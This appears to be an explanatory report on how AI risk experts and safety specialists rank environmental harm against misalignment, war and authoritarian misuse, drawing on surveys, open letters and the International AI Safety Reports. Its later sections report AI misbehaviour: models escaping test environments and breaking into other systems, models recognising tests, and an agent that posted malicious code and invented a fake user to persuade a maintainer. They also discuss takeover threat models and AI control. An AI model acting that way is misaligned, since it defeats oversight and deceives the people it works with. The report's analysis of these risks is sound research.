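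A second expert named environmental risk as a top risk. This person said it was "already severe without AI", that AI was adding a significant portion, and that nobody was likely to deal with it in the present political situation.

A third expert disagreed, and kept to that position after seeing the other answers. This expert expected only minor or moderate harm where companies have good environmental governance, efficient infrastructure and controls over the whole life of their equipment, and severe harm where such governance is weak or missing. The second and third experts disagree about whether anyone will make data centre operators act responsibly, but not necessarily about what data centres do to the environment.

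Other comments concerned who would suffer. One expert listed strain on electricity grids, water taken for cooling and people losing the use of land to data centres. Another pointed to conflicts over where to build them, which could hurt the operators too. The panel considered providers of computing and data only minimally vulnerable to most AI risks, but environmental harm was one of the exceptions.

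One panellist rated the finance sector extremely vulnerable because natural disasters are becoming more frequent and severe, which makes insurers' models unreliable. That's a reasonable worry, but AI causes only part of climate change. An expert who considered all of climate change would give a much higher probability of catastrophe than one who counted only the damage AI adds. The instructions didn't make clear which to rate, and a panellist rating a different risk asked whether the scores were meant to capture "absolute harm" or a contrast with a world without AI.

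The ambiguity affects other risks too, since fraud and propaganda also existed before AI. But it probably inflates the environmental figure more than the misalignment figure, because hardly any harm from misaligned AI would happen without AI.

Experts also had different policies in mind when they imagined "pragmatic mitigations". One person rating misalignment expected a good deal of improvement from "AI control", meaning techniques for keeping a system from doing damage even if its goals are wrong. The same person attributed much of the reduction in risk to two ambitious policies, slowing AI progress and forcing laboratories to adopt basic security. Slower progress would presumably also mean fewer new data centres, but experts who commented on environmental harm described a world in which construction continues. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the scenario description short and accept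 that experts may have filled in the details differently. These differences could explain part of the gap between 9% and 12%.

### What the whole panel worried about most

The expertise rule did not apply when all 272 panellists picked their top three concerns. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by power centralization (23.5%) and disinformation and influence (22.1%). Dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality tied at 21.6%. Misalignment got 18%, according to PPC Land.

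Environmental harm finished outside the top five, so at most 21.6% of the panel chose it, and the share may be far lower. Each expert had three choices, so the percentages for all 24 risks add up to at most 300. The top five account for about 116, which leaves an average of less than 10% for each of the other 19.

The votes allow a better comparison than the severity scores in one respect, because the same people considered every risk, but the result still depends on who was on the panel. A risk needed about 59 votes to place fifth. If all 34 environmental experts had voted for their own subject, they would still have needed 25 more votes, whereas the 125 misalignment experts could have put misalignment first on their own.

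Expertise in a risk didn't guarantee a vote for it. If PPC Land's 18% figure is right, about 49 people chose misalignment, so at least 76 of the 125 who claimed expertise in it were more worried about other risks. AI's lack of transparency was the most commonly claimed area of expertise, with 163 people, but it didn't reach the top five.

The two rankings also differ on other risks. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth as a concern but twentieth for severity, while competitive dynamics had the second-highest severity score but was not among the top five concerns. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may have chosen risks outside their own field because those risks were prominent, or may have cared about things the severity scale doesn't measure.

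With 24 risks and so many of them above 10%, every expert had to leave out some that they took seriously. The vote does show that environmental harm was a leading worry for a minority of these experts, and that weapons, concentrated power and disinformation were leading worries for more of them.

### The $100 billion threshold

The study sets its threshold for catastrophe at 1 million deaths or a financial toll of $100 billion, which equates one death with $100,000. Anyone who values a life at more than that will find the financial threshold too low.

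The catastrophic threshold may be even easier to reach than it looks. Several comments on scams, cyberattacks and false information put it at $20 billion a year, which is $100 billion spread over the five years. Whoever wrote them was evidently adding up annual losses rather than imagining a single disaster. The researchers had raised the threshold from $10 billion after testing the questionnaire, because some risks already caused more damage than that every year.

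A panellist rating inequality and unemployment calculated that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 a year were out of work for one year, they would lose $100 billion in pay. The panellist noted that this is a "catastrophic" harm even in a future where society as a whole is flourishing.

The damage from carbon emissions can be added up in the same way. If a tonne of carbon dioxide does $200 of damage, AI would cause a $100 billion catastrophe by adding 500 million tonnes over five years, even without devastating any continent. Nobody knows how many of the 34 raters reasoned this way. But inequality and environmental harm both spread their damage thinly over many people, and both stayed above 10% with mitigation, as we would expect if some raters were adding up small losses.

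The threshold could also have lowered the scores for environmental harm. Saeri and colleagues suspect that experts can more easily picture a security disaster crossing the threshold than a gradual change doing so, so they may have scored slow harms too low.

The top of the scale matters more for alignment. Because nothing ranks above "catastrophic", human extinction gets the same score as a $100 billion loss. A 10% chance of losing $150 billion and a 10% chance of everyone dying would be equal on the catastrophic measure. AI safety specialists who put alignment first usually do so because they think the worst case is extinction, and the panel's 12% and 9% can't confirm or refute that reasoning.

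The scale also treats authoritarian rule oddly. It rates the breakdown of democratic institutions and an "authoritarian takeover" as severe, one level below a $100 billion loss. They count as catastrophic only if the harm to democracy is global or the authoritarian rule is permanent. The researchers admit that permanent authoritarian rule may be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to 1 million.

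### Harm after 2030

The researchers chose a five-year period because a shorter one would have tied the answers to what AI could already do, and they feared that ten or fifteen years would add a lot of uncertainty for little benefit. The scores therefore leave out everything after September 2030.

A panellist who followed the instructions strictly would have counted only the damage emissions do by 2030, and might well have concluded that it was small. This limit leaves out much of the reason to worry about emissions, because carbon dioxide released in 2028 will still be warming the planet decades later.

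The cut-off also excludes much of the reason to worry about misalignment. One expert expected that by 2030 AI systems would reliably complete engineering tasks that take a person 40 to 80 hours, and thought that would be enough for a misaligned system to mount sustained attacks on critical infrastructure. Another expected no single superintelligent system in the study period, only many narrow ones causing smaller economic and social damage. On the second view, the worst outcomes would come after the period ends. A longer period would raise both figures, but we can't tell from the study which would rise more.

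### Who volunteers to rate a risk

Besides the general problem that anxious people may be more likely to volunteer, Saeri and colleagues warn that experts may worry most about their own speciality. They also cite research showing that specialists often assign much higher probabilities to extreme events than forecasters with good track records do.

The panel's estimates are high. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, the chance of at least one would be 85%. The researchers caution against combining the figures this way because catastrophes would probably share causes. Estimates for 2030 from forecasting tournaments ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%, but the threshold for catastrophe was far higher.

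A different group rated each risk, so there's no reason to assume that every group exaggerated equally. Suppose a representative sample of experts would give both environmental harm and misalignment an 8% chance of catastrophe. If the environmental volunteers overstated that chance by half and the misalignment volunteers by an eighth, the published figures would be 12% and 9%.

There is some reason to suspect such a difference. The people who rated misalignment included sceptics, whose low scores pulled the average down. Some of them argued that AI systems have no goals of their own. No published comment on environmental harm dismisses it in that way. Someone who thinks AI's electricity use is trivial has little reason to study it or to claim expertise in it on a survey.

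The best check would be to look at the experts who rated both environmental harm and misalignment. The data are public, so anyone can do this. If environmental experts claimed expertise in misalignment as often as the rest of the panel did, about 16 people rated both.

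## Surveys of specialists in AI safety

No published survey seems to cover how AI safety specialists rank environmental costs against the other dangers of AI. Existing surveys cover which disasters they expect and which work they think deserves more money, and the answers give some indication of their views on alignment, war and authoritarian misuse. The samples range from 7 to about 125 people, so the results are much rougher than those for AI researchers at large.

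### Five ways AI could cause a catastrophe

In August 2020, Alexis Carlier, Sam Clarke and Jonas Schuett sent a survey to 135 AI safety and governance researchers, who worked at leading organisations in the field or independently. The team asked them to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to estimate how likely each of five scenarios was to have been the cause. Seventy-five replied, a response rate of 56%, compared with 15% for AI Impacts' 2023 survey of AI researchers. The team published a summary in 2021 as *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*.

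Three of the scenarios involve AI systems with the wrong goals. In "Superintelligence", named after Nick Bostrom's book, a single hostile system quickly becomes capable of dominating the world. In another, developers accidentally train many systems to seek influence, and humanity loses control once those systems are powerful enough. In the third, slower scenario, systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a commentary on the survey, gives the example of a robot policeman that lowers the crime rate by making crimes hard to report.

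People cause the catastrophe in the other two scenarios. "War" means a conflict between humans that AI makes worse, whether fought with AI-enabled or nuclear weapons. "Misuse" covers other deliberate uses of AI. The commentary's examples include terrorists with new bioweapons and a dictatorship that uses AI to crush dissent permanently.

No scenario came out clearly ahead. The median estimates for all five were between 10% and 12.5%, and the catch-all "other" got 20%. But respondents disagreed with each other. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more, while 64% of respondents gave three or more of the scenarios 10% or less. Their confidence was low, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 (answers picked at random) to 6 (certain).

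These percentages are shares of the total risk. According to the commentary, the median respondent put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 10%. Someone who put it at 10% and gave war a 12% share of the risk would put the chance of a catastrophic AI war at 1.2%.

The median respondent gave the three scenarios in which AI has the wrong goals a combined 50%, while war and misuse together averaged about a quarter. Alignment was therefore the largest worry, though some of its lead may be due to the list including three alignment scenarios.

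Respondents also tended to give somewhat higher estimates to scenarios close to their own work. Those in government and policy were more concerned about war and misuse, while those in technical work were more concerned about systems with the wrong goals. The commentary estimates the difference at roughly 10% against 15%, but describes the graphs behind this estimate as hard to read. The difference is small but larger than the gap between the highest and lowest of the five medians, so war could easily have ranked first in a sample with more policy people.

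Environmental costs could only have appeared under "other". Some respondents explained what they meant by "other", and at least a few of them described variations on the listed scenarios. A respondent who was very worried about data centres might still have left them out, because the question was about existential catastrophes and few people expect emissions from computing to cause one on their own. Carlier and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios overlap and advise taking the results "with a grain of salt".

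The answers are more than six years old, and opinion was already shifting then. Since their first year in the field, 69% of respondents had lowered their estimate for the "Superintelligence" scenario. But interviews with safety specialists between March 2023 and February 2024 found a similar mixture of views. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports that takeover by unaligned AI was the most common account of how an existential disaster might happen, although some interviewees rejected the assumptions behind this account and others put more emphasis on threats such as instability and extreme inequality.

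### Why experts disagree about catastrophe

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and compared safety researchers with academics and people in industry. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives the average ratings for five of them.

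| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Artificial general intelligence is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

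The groups have very different views on whether people could simply switch off a misbehaving system, but surprisingly similar views on whether advanced systems will develop a drive to preserve themselves.

Safety researchers made up 9.3% of the 111 respondents, or about ten people. There were probably fewer, because all nine of their published averages are multiples of one seventh (1.57 is 11/7 and 4.71 is 33/7), as they would be if seven people had answered. Most of them had been through the same Cambridge fellowship, which funded the survey and at which Field was a fellow. Their averages are a decent guide to what a handful of colleagues believed. The exact figures mean little, but the differences are large enough that a bigger sample would probably show them too.

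Field found that opinions across the whole sample fell into two groups. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that the off switch would work, and that talk of catastrophe was exaggerated. Those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected it to develop drives such as self-preservation, and wanted more caution. Safety researchers were more likely to be in the second group.

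Many of the experts didn't know the basic vocabulary of AI safety. A third had at most heard of the alignment problem, and 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that capable systems will tend to pursue certain subgoals, such as staying switched on, whatever their final goal is. Field writes in the abstract that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but in the detailed results 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well.

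Respondents who knew AI safety terms were also more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, which means supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought we could always turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. It may also be that people who already fear a catastrophe are more likely to read the research. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that the risks are overstated was 0.23, so familiarity with the concept accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief.

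Field's own experiment gives some reason to doubt the explanation. Each respondent read one of four short texts, three of which warned about AI or other powerful technologies, and then rated the statements again. Their opinions hardly changed, though a five-minute excerpt is a weak test of what a proper education in the subject would do.

None of the nine statements concerns the environment, war or surveillance. Respondents could raise such matters in an open question that asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk. One wrote that the most pressing current risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". Another complained that people focus on rogue AI and overlook harms that build up slowly, such as fake news, automation that increases inequality, and autonomous weapons that lead to more military confrontation.

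Field published a selection of these answers without the writers' professions, so the person worried about corporations may have been an academic with no connection to AI safety. None of the 14 published answers mentions energy, emissions or water, but people weren't asked to list every danger they cared about.

### Where technical specialists would spend $10 million

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked which technical research would do most to make AI reliable and secure. They divided the subject into 105 areas and invited 515 researchers, mainly people who had written important papers on those areas. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 of them rated the areas they knew about.

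Respondents rated each area from 1 to 5 on importance and tractability. An area was important if solving its problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage. It was tractable if an extra $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress. Multiplying the two average ratings gave a "promise" score with a maximum of 25.

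| Research area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Testing models' knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Monitoring what AI agents do | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
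| Testing models' hacking abilities | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

With so few raters, the order at the top is close to arbitrary. If one of the three people who gave the first area a 5 for importance had given it a 4, that area would have dropped to third. Specialists' general preference for testing and monitoring over theory is more reliable. The sixth area, finding a model's hidden harmful abilities, scored 18.59 with 16 raters.

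Ratings for importance and tractability sometimes diverged widely. Respondents gave access control, which includes protecting a model from theft, 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability. A funder with $10 million would do better to spend it elsewhere, even though specialists consider the problem serious. Respondents were not asked about environmental costs, which could have a similar profile or the opposite one.

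None of the 105 areas concerns AI's energy use, water use or emissions. "Datacenter security" is about theft and sabotage, and energy grids are mentioned only as a place where networks of AI agents might cause instability. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately limited the list to technical work on models and their immediate surroundings, leaving out governance and AI's wider social effects. The $10 billion harm threshold would not have ruled out environmental research, since 50 million tonnes of carbon dioxide would cause that much harm at $200 a tonne.

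Because of its design, the survey also revealed little about views on military use and authoritarian misuse. No area dealt directly with military use of AI. One dealt with preventing the concentration of power, but it got too few ratings to be ranked, as did every area under fairness, ethics and privacy. Respondents chose subjects they knew, so the shortage of ratings reflects their expertise rather than what they thought was important. Of the 43 who gave details about themselves, 84% specialised in machine learning or computer science and 7% in public policy.

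### More money for preventing takeovers by people

Leaders of the field answered quite differently when the question wasn't restricted to technical work. In February 2026, the organisers of an invitation-only summit on existential risk surveyed attendees, 59 of whom agreed to have their answers published. The organisers asked whether people working on existential risk should put more or less effort into addressing various dangers. Of the 59, 43 wanted more effort on the danger of humans using AI to seize power, for example to create a permanent authoritarian state. On a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more), that danger averaged +0.78, while takeover by misaligned AI averaged −0.14.

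The question was about additional effort, and alignment already gets a lot of the field's attention, so the answers don't show that the leaders had stopped worrying about misalignment. One respondent said that all the problems were extremely important and that the answers mainly reflected which were most neglected. Respondents who expected AI to be able to do more than 90% of jobs by 2032 leaned towards more effort on misaligned AI, while those who expected this later leaned towards less.

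Only 15% of the specialists said technical safety research deserved significantly more resources, placing it tenth of 14 kinds of work. Advocacy and policy ranked near the top. The same specialists could therefore rank alignment first when asked what might end human civilisation, but authoritarian misuse first when asked what should get more funding.

One critic objected that the organisers had invited people from a single circle, which represented perhaps 30% of thinking on the subject, and had given them a reading list that promoted concern about human takeovers. An organiser replied that attendees had voted up many of the essays raising that concern, and that many had probably answered the survey before reading them. Both points seem fair. The survey is good evidence about an influential circle but weaker evidence about the field as a whole. The organisers' summary gives no result for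 environmental costs.

### What a missing question can tell us

The Delphi panel run by Saeri and colleagues rated environmental harm, but its members were AI risk experts of every kind. For safety specialists in particular, the best available evidence is that the people who survey them repeatedly omit the subject from their questionnaires.

The absence of environmental costs from these lists is some evidence that they were not a regular topic among these experts, because the lists came from the field's own discussions. Carlier and colleagues chose the scenarios that had been most prominent in earlier debates. Field drew the nine statements from 42 interviews in which AI experts responded to the standard arguments for existential risk. O'Brien and colleagues started from recent reviews of the research and consulted about 15 experts, who could suggest additions. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found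 a similar pattern in published papers, where environmental concerns were almost entirely confined to AI ethics.

As with the list in the AI Impacts survey, the omission is much weaker evidence of what the respondents believe. These surveys can't distinguish a specialist who considers the harm small from one who considers it large but thinks climate scientists and energy regulators are better placed to deal with it.

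Specialists can misjudge what their colleagues think, so asking a few of them wouldn't settle how the field ranks these concerns. For *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop surveyed about 125 alignment researchers on their own opinions and on what they thought the community believed. The researchers accurately predicted each other's favourite research directions. But they wrongly thought that most of the others expected artificial general intelligence within five years, and that most saw making AI more capable as incompatible with making it safe. A specialist who says that nobody in the field cares about AI's water use could be similarly mistaken.

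The survey by Berg and colleagues also casts doubt on one explanation for the silence, that safety researchers are politically hostile to environmentalism. About 55% of respondents called themselves progressive to some extent, and only four people called themselves conservative. The team recruited almost all respondents through posts on a single online forum, so the true proportions may differ. But conservatives would have to be badly underrepresented in the sample for politics to explain much.

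A direct survey wouldn't need to be large. In a random sample of 59 specialists, a result of 50% would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. That is too wide to rank two risks that cause similar levels of concern, but narrow enough to show whether most specialists worry about environmental costs or hardly any do.

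## Public statements and international expert reports

The two best-known public warnings about advanced AI don't mention electricity, emissions or water, although many leading AI safety specialists signed them. The most ambitious international report on AI risk had a chapter on environmental harm in 2025 but not in 2026. No survey has shown how specialists rank environmental harm against other AI risks, and these omissions don't show it either, because the organisers of a public statement choose its subject, and the explanation given for leaving out the chapter did not call environmental harm minor.

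### The statements of 2023 and 2025

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organisation in San Francisco, published a 22-word statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside other large-scale risks "such as pandemics and nuclear war". The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who did much of the early work on modern neural networks, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

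Extinction is the only danger from AI that the sentence mentions. Signatories didn't have to agree on what would cause it, so people could sign whether they feared misaligned systems or terrorists using AI to design a virus. The sentence doesn't mention mass surveillance, autonomous weapons or data centres.

The statement also omits climate change, which the organisers might have listed next to pandemics and nuclear war. But one signatory was Bill McKibben, who wrote one of the first popular books on global warming and has campaigned against fossil fuels for decades, so he almost certainly did not mean that emissions are unimportant.

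The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, released the second statement on 22 October 2025, the day Bloomberg published *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably and the public strongly supports it. According to Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), the institute defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks.

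More than 50,000 people signed the open letter, though very few of them can be AI safety specialists. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* describes them as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. They include Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell, as well as five Nobel laureates, a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry.

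The statement itself names no dangers, but in the press release the organisers listed economic displacement, disempowerment, the loss of civil liberties, the erosion of dignity and human control, risks to national security, and possibly extinction. Authoritarian misuse and military use might fit under civil liberties and national security, but environmental harm does not fit under any item. The environment comes up only among AI's potential benefits. The organisers want controllable AI tools for fields including energy, and Mary Robinson, a former Irish president and climate campaigner, said that AI could help "protect our planet".

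Signatories gave different accounts of what they had signed. Russell called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore thought creating superintelligent machines would be immoral as well as dangerous, and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complained about companies that want to "turn us all into slop junkies". Their signatures show that all three wanted superintelligence held back, but not that they would rank the dangers of AI in the same order.

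Organisers who want many signatures have a reason to leave out anything that would put some people off. Suppose that 80 of 100 experts would sign a warning about extinction, and 70 would sign one about data centres. A statement with both warnings would attract at most 70 signatures, and as few as 50 if the two groups overlapped as little as possible. The organisers would get more signatures by leaving out data centres, even though most of the experts are worried about them. A short statement with many signatures is therefore good evidence that the signatories accept what is in it, but poor evidence of their views on issues it omits.

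### The October 2026 letter on containment

About 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Hinton and Bengio, signed an open letter on 13 October 2026. They called for an international body to set standards for containing AI models that can carry out cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). Containment here means keeping a model cut off from computers it isn't supposed to reach. In tests earlier that year, several models had escaped poorly secured environments and broken into other organisations' systems.

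The signatories wanted developers to isolate advanced models from outside networks at first, under independent oversight. They also wanted serious incidents recorded in a register that would eventually be public. A month earlier, six companies had signed a White House accord on voluntary safety measures, and the scientists argued that voluntary commitments weren't enough.

All of these demands concern hacking and the control of AI systems, and none concerns energy, emissions, government surveillance or lethal drones. The letter makes more sense as a response to a run of security incidents than as a ranking of risks, because a ranking would imply that Hinton had stopped worrying about authoritarian misuse.

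The letter is better evidence of what some researchers disagree about. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, didn't sign. He has argued that the incidents were mainly engineering failures rather than signs of an existential risk. That dispute is about alignment and control, so refusing to sign on those grounds would not show how he ranks the other risks.

### The International AI Safety Reports of 2025 and 2026

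The *International AI Safety Report*, at more than 150 pages, can cover many more risks than a one-sentence statement. Governments asked for this regular review of the science, chaired by Bengio, after the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in 2023. The first edition appeared in January 2025. The second (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) appeared on 3 February 2026, the same day as its official press release, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (PR Newswire, 2026).

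Both editions sort risks into the same three groups, so their chapters are easy to compare.

| Group | Chapters in 2025 | Chapters in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Fake content that harms individuals; manipulation of public opinion; cyberattacks; biological and chemical attacks | AI-generated content and crime; influence and manipulation; cyberattacks; biological and chemical risks |
| Malfunctions | Reliability; bias; loss of control | Reliability; loss of control |
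| Systemic risks | Labour market; global divide in AI research; market concentration; environment; privacy; copyright | Labour market; human autonomy |

The number of risk chapters fell from thirteen to eight. The first two groups hardly changed, apart from losing the chapter on bias. Five of the six chapters on systemic risks disappeared, including the one on the environment. A new chapter covers human autonomy, meaning people's ability to make their own informed choices.

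The International AI Safety Report 2025 calls general-purpose AI a moderate but rapidly growing contributor to environmental harm through its energy use and emissions. It gives the subject its own chapter, as it does loss of control. The executive summary of the 2026 edition treats energy as a constraint on AI development rather than a source of environmental harm, stating that progress could slow by 2030 because of "bottlenecks in data or energy".

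**Alignment and loss of control.** Both editions have a chapter on scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control. The 2025 edition reported that some experts called these scenarios implausible and others called them likely. In 2026 Bengio and colleagues judge that current systems lack the abilities to cause loss of control but are getting better at relevant skills, such as working autonomously. They add that models have become more likely to recognise when they are being tested, so developers could miss a dangerous ability before release. The 2026 chapter on loss of control is the longest of the eight risk chapters, at about eight pages, but four others are about seven pages long.

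**Military use.** Neither edition has a chapter on armed forces. The nearest chapters, on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons, cover any attacker who might use AI, including criminals and groups associated with states. Both editions are also limited to general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task, so they exclude a program built only to guide a drone to its target.

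**Authoritarian misuse** has no chapter of its own either. The closest match is the chapter on influence and manipulation, which isn't limited to governments. The 2025 edition came a little closer, with chapters on privacy and market concentration that bear on surveillance and concentration of power. The 2026 edition dropped both, along with the chapter on the environment. In a foreword to the 2026 edition, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw still mentions concentration of power among the wider challenges the report covers.

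In a footnote to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues list environmental impacts, bias, privacy and copyright as subjects that the 2025 edition addressed but the narrower new edition does not focus on. Computer Weekly reported in *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026) that the new edition covers threats to the environment, but the report's table of contents doesn't support this.

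### Why the environmental chapter went

In the foreword, Bengio explains that the team narrowed the scope after extensive consultation to "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. He reasons that a careful review of the evidence is especially valuable because so much about these risks is uncertain, and that a narrower report would complement other efforts, including a new United Nations scientific panel on AI. In the report itself, Bengio and colleagues add that policymakers face the hardest choices where scientific understanding is most limited.

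Neither reason depends on how much harm a risk does. A risk could lose its chapter because scientists already understand it well or because someone else is reviewing it. The cut therefore doesn't imply that data centres are harmless, any more than it implies that privacy doesn't matter.

The new scope isn't entirely consistent. Job losses are as much a broad social effect of AI as emissions are, yet the report kept its chapter on the labour market. The team could also have argued for keeping the environment on the grounds that the largest and newest models use the most power, so their energy demand arises at the frontier too. The choice probably reflects what people who work on AI safety consider central to their subject, but it isn't a ranking by severity.

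The Bletchley summit's declaration also emphasised dangers from frontier AI, such as misuse, loss of control and cyberattacks, and Bengio and colleagues cite it to justify their focus. They note that it recognised broader concerns too, and give human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy as examples. Neither set of examples includes the environment.

The report also doesn't necessarily represent the views of its contributors, its advisory panel or even Bengio, according to a disclaimer. More than 100 experts took part, and the senior advisers ranged from Hinton to Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist well known for doubting dramatic claims about AI. The advisory panel, nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, gave only technical feedback.

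### Dario Amodei's essays of 2026

Individuals can rank risks more freely than committees can. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published two essays on the dangers of AI in 2026. The first, released on 26 January, was about 20,000 words long, according to *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* (Kahn, 2026).

*The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) covers five risks to civilisation. An abstract of the paper lists AI systems that develop unpredictable or misaligned goals first, followed by individuals and small groups who use AI to make biological weapons or cyberweapons. The third risk is misuse by large actors, which could end in a worldwide totalitarian state. Amodei's remedies for it include export controls on hardware and legal limits on AI-powered surveillance. Alignment and authoritarian misuse are therefore both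 near the top of the list.

Journalists reordered Amodei's warnings. Quartz mentioned bioterrorism first, then autocracy, labour-market upheaval and the concentration of wealth. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) began with massive job losses. None of these summaries includes environmental harm. They also differ in what they put first, so the order in which someone lists AI's dangers is a poor guide to how that person ranks them.

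Amodei's second, much shorter essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", appeared on 12 September. Isaac (2026) reported in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* that Amodei called for developers to improve AI's capabilities more slowly, so that work on preventing harm could keep up. Amodei also wanted independent auditors and international rules. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, one danger was that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months.

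A few days earlier, the researcher Jacob Coxon had left Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown, in call echoed by rivals*. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind quickly agreed with Amodei that development should slow down. Brewster (2026) reported in *'Dario is right'* that Musk's entire comment was "Dario is right".

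These men run companies that sell AI, and it is hard to tell which way that biases them. Warning that a product could overpower humanity also advertises how powerful it is, and a general slowdown would be easier on companies already in the lead than on those trying to catch up. But Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and telling investors that its product might kill them is unlikely to help sell those shares. Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, calls such warnings astonishing admissions.

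The bias is more obvious on environmental harm. Anthropic and its rivals need so much computing power that new limits on data centres' electricity or water use would immediately raise their costs. Their silence on the subject is weak evidence that the harm is small, because they would have a reason to keep quiet even if it were large. A university researcher's silence would be slightly better evidence.

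Robinson Meyer uses climate change to judge AI companies' candour in Heatmap News' *Climate Is Looming Over the AI Existential Risk Conversation* (2026). Meyer compares Anthropic with Exxon, whose own scientists concluded by the early 1980s that burning fossil fuels could have "potentially catastrophic" effects on the climate. One of them warned that only five to ten years might remain before hard choices about energy became critical. The comparison is about how a company behaves when its researchers think its product is dangerous, not about the product's electricity use.

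### Hinton and Christiano in Toronto

Paul Christiano is closer to being purely an AI safety specialist. At OpenAI, he helped introduce reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. He now advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, runs the Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation (Nichols, 2026, *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*). From 9 to 11 November 2026, he gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, an annual series on AI safety hosted by Hinton (AI Safety Foundation, *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026*).

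Christiano opened the first lecture by saying that he sees a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, which he called "the most important sentence". He meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and people would be as unable to stop them as one person is to stop the US military. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes him putting the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. Christiano hopes that governments will intervene to lower it.

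A week later, Christiano put the risk of AI takeover at about 10% for the next year alone, stressing that he spoke as a private citizen and not for the board. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, he thought the risk would be significantly higher if developers raced without precautions. The two estimates are compatible if the danger is growing. A 10% risk in the first year, followed by about 25% in each of the next two, gives a cumulative risk of roughly 50% over three years.

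Hinton also talked mainly about alignment. He stressed that a system can be highly intelligent without sharing people's goals, and he compared people supervising a much more intelligent system to a five-year-old in charge of a tough adult. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports that Hinton and Christiano both see training on human ratings as a temporary fix, because models learn to get high scores rather than to help people. Christiano gave the example of an AI agent that posted malicious code during a safety test and then invented a fake user to persuade the software's maintainer that its request was reasonable.

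Hinton estimates a 10% to 20% chance that AI will destroy humanity over the next few decades. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, objected that this figure is "not grounded on science". *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports Hinton's reply that he wasn't predicting anything specific and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. Huang is right that no experiment produced the number, but the bus analogy works for anyone who accepts even a rough version of the estimate, and it explains why people who hold such estimates put alignment first.

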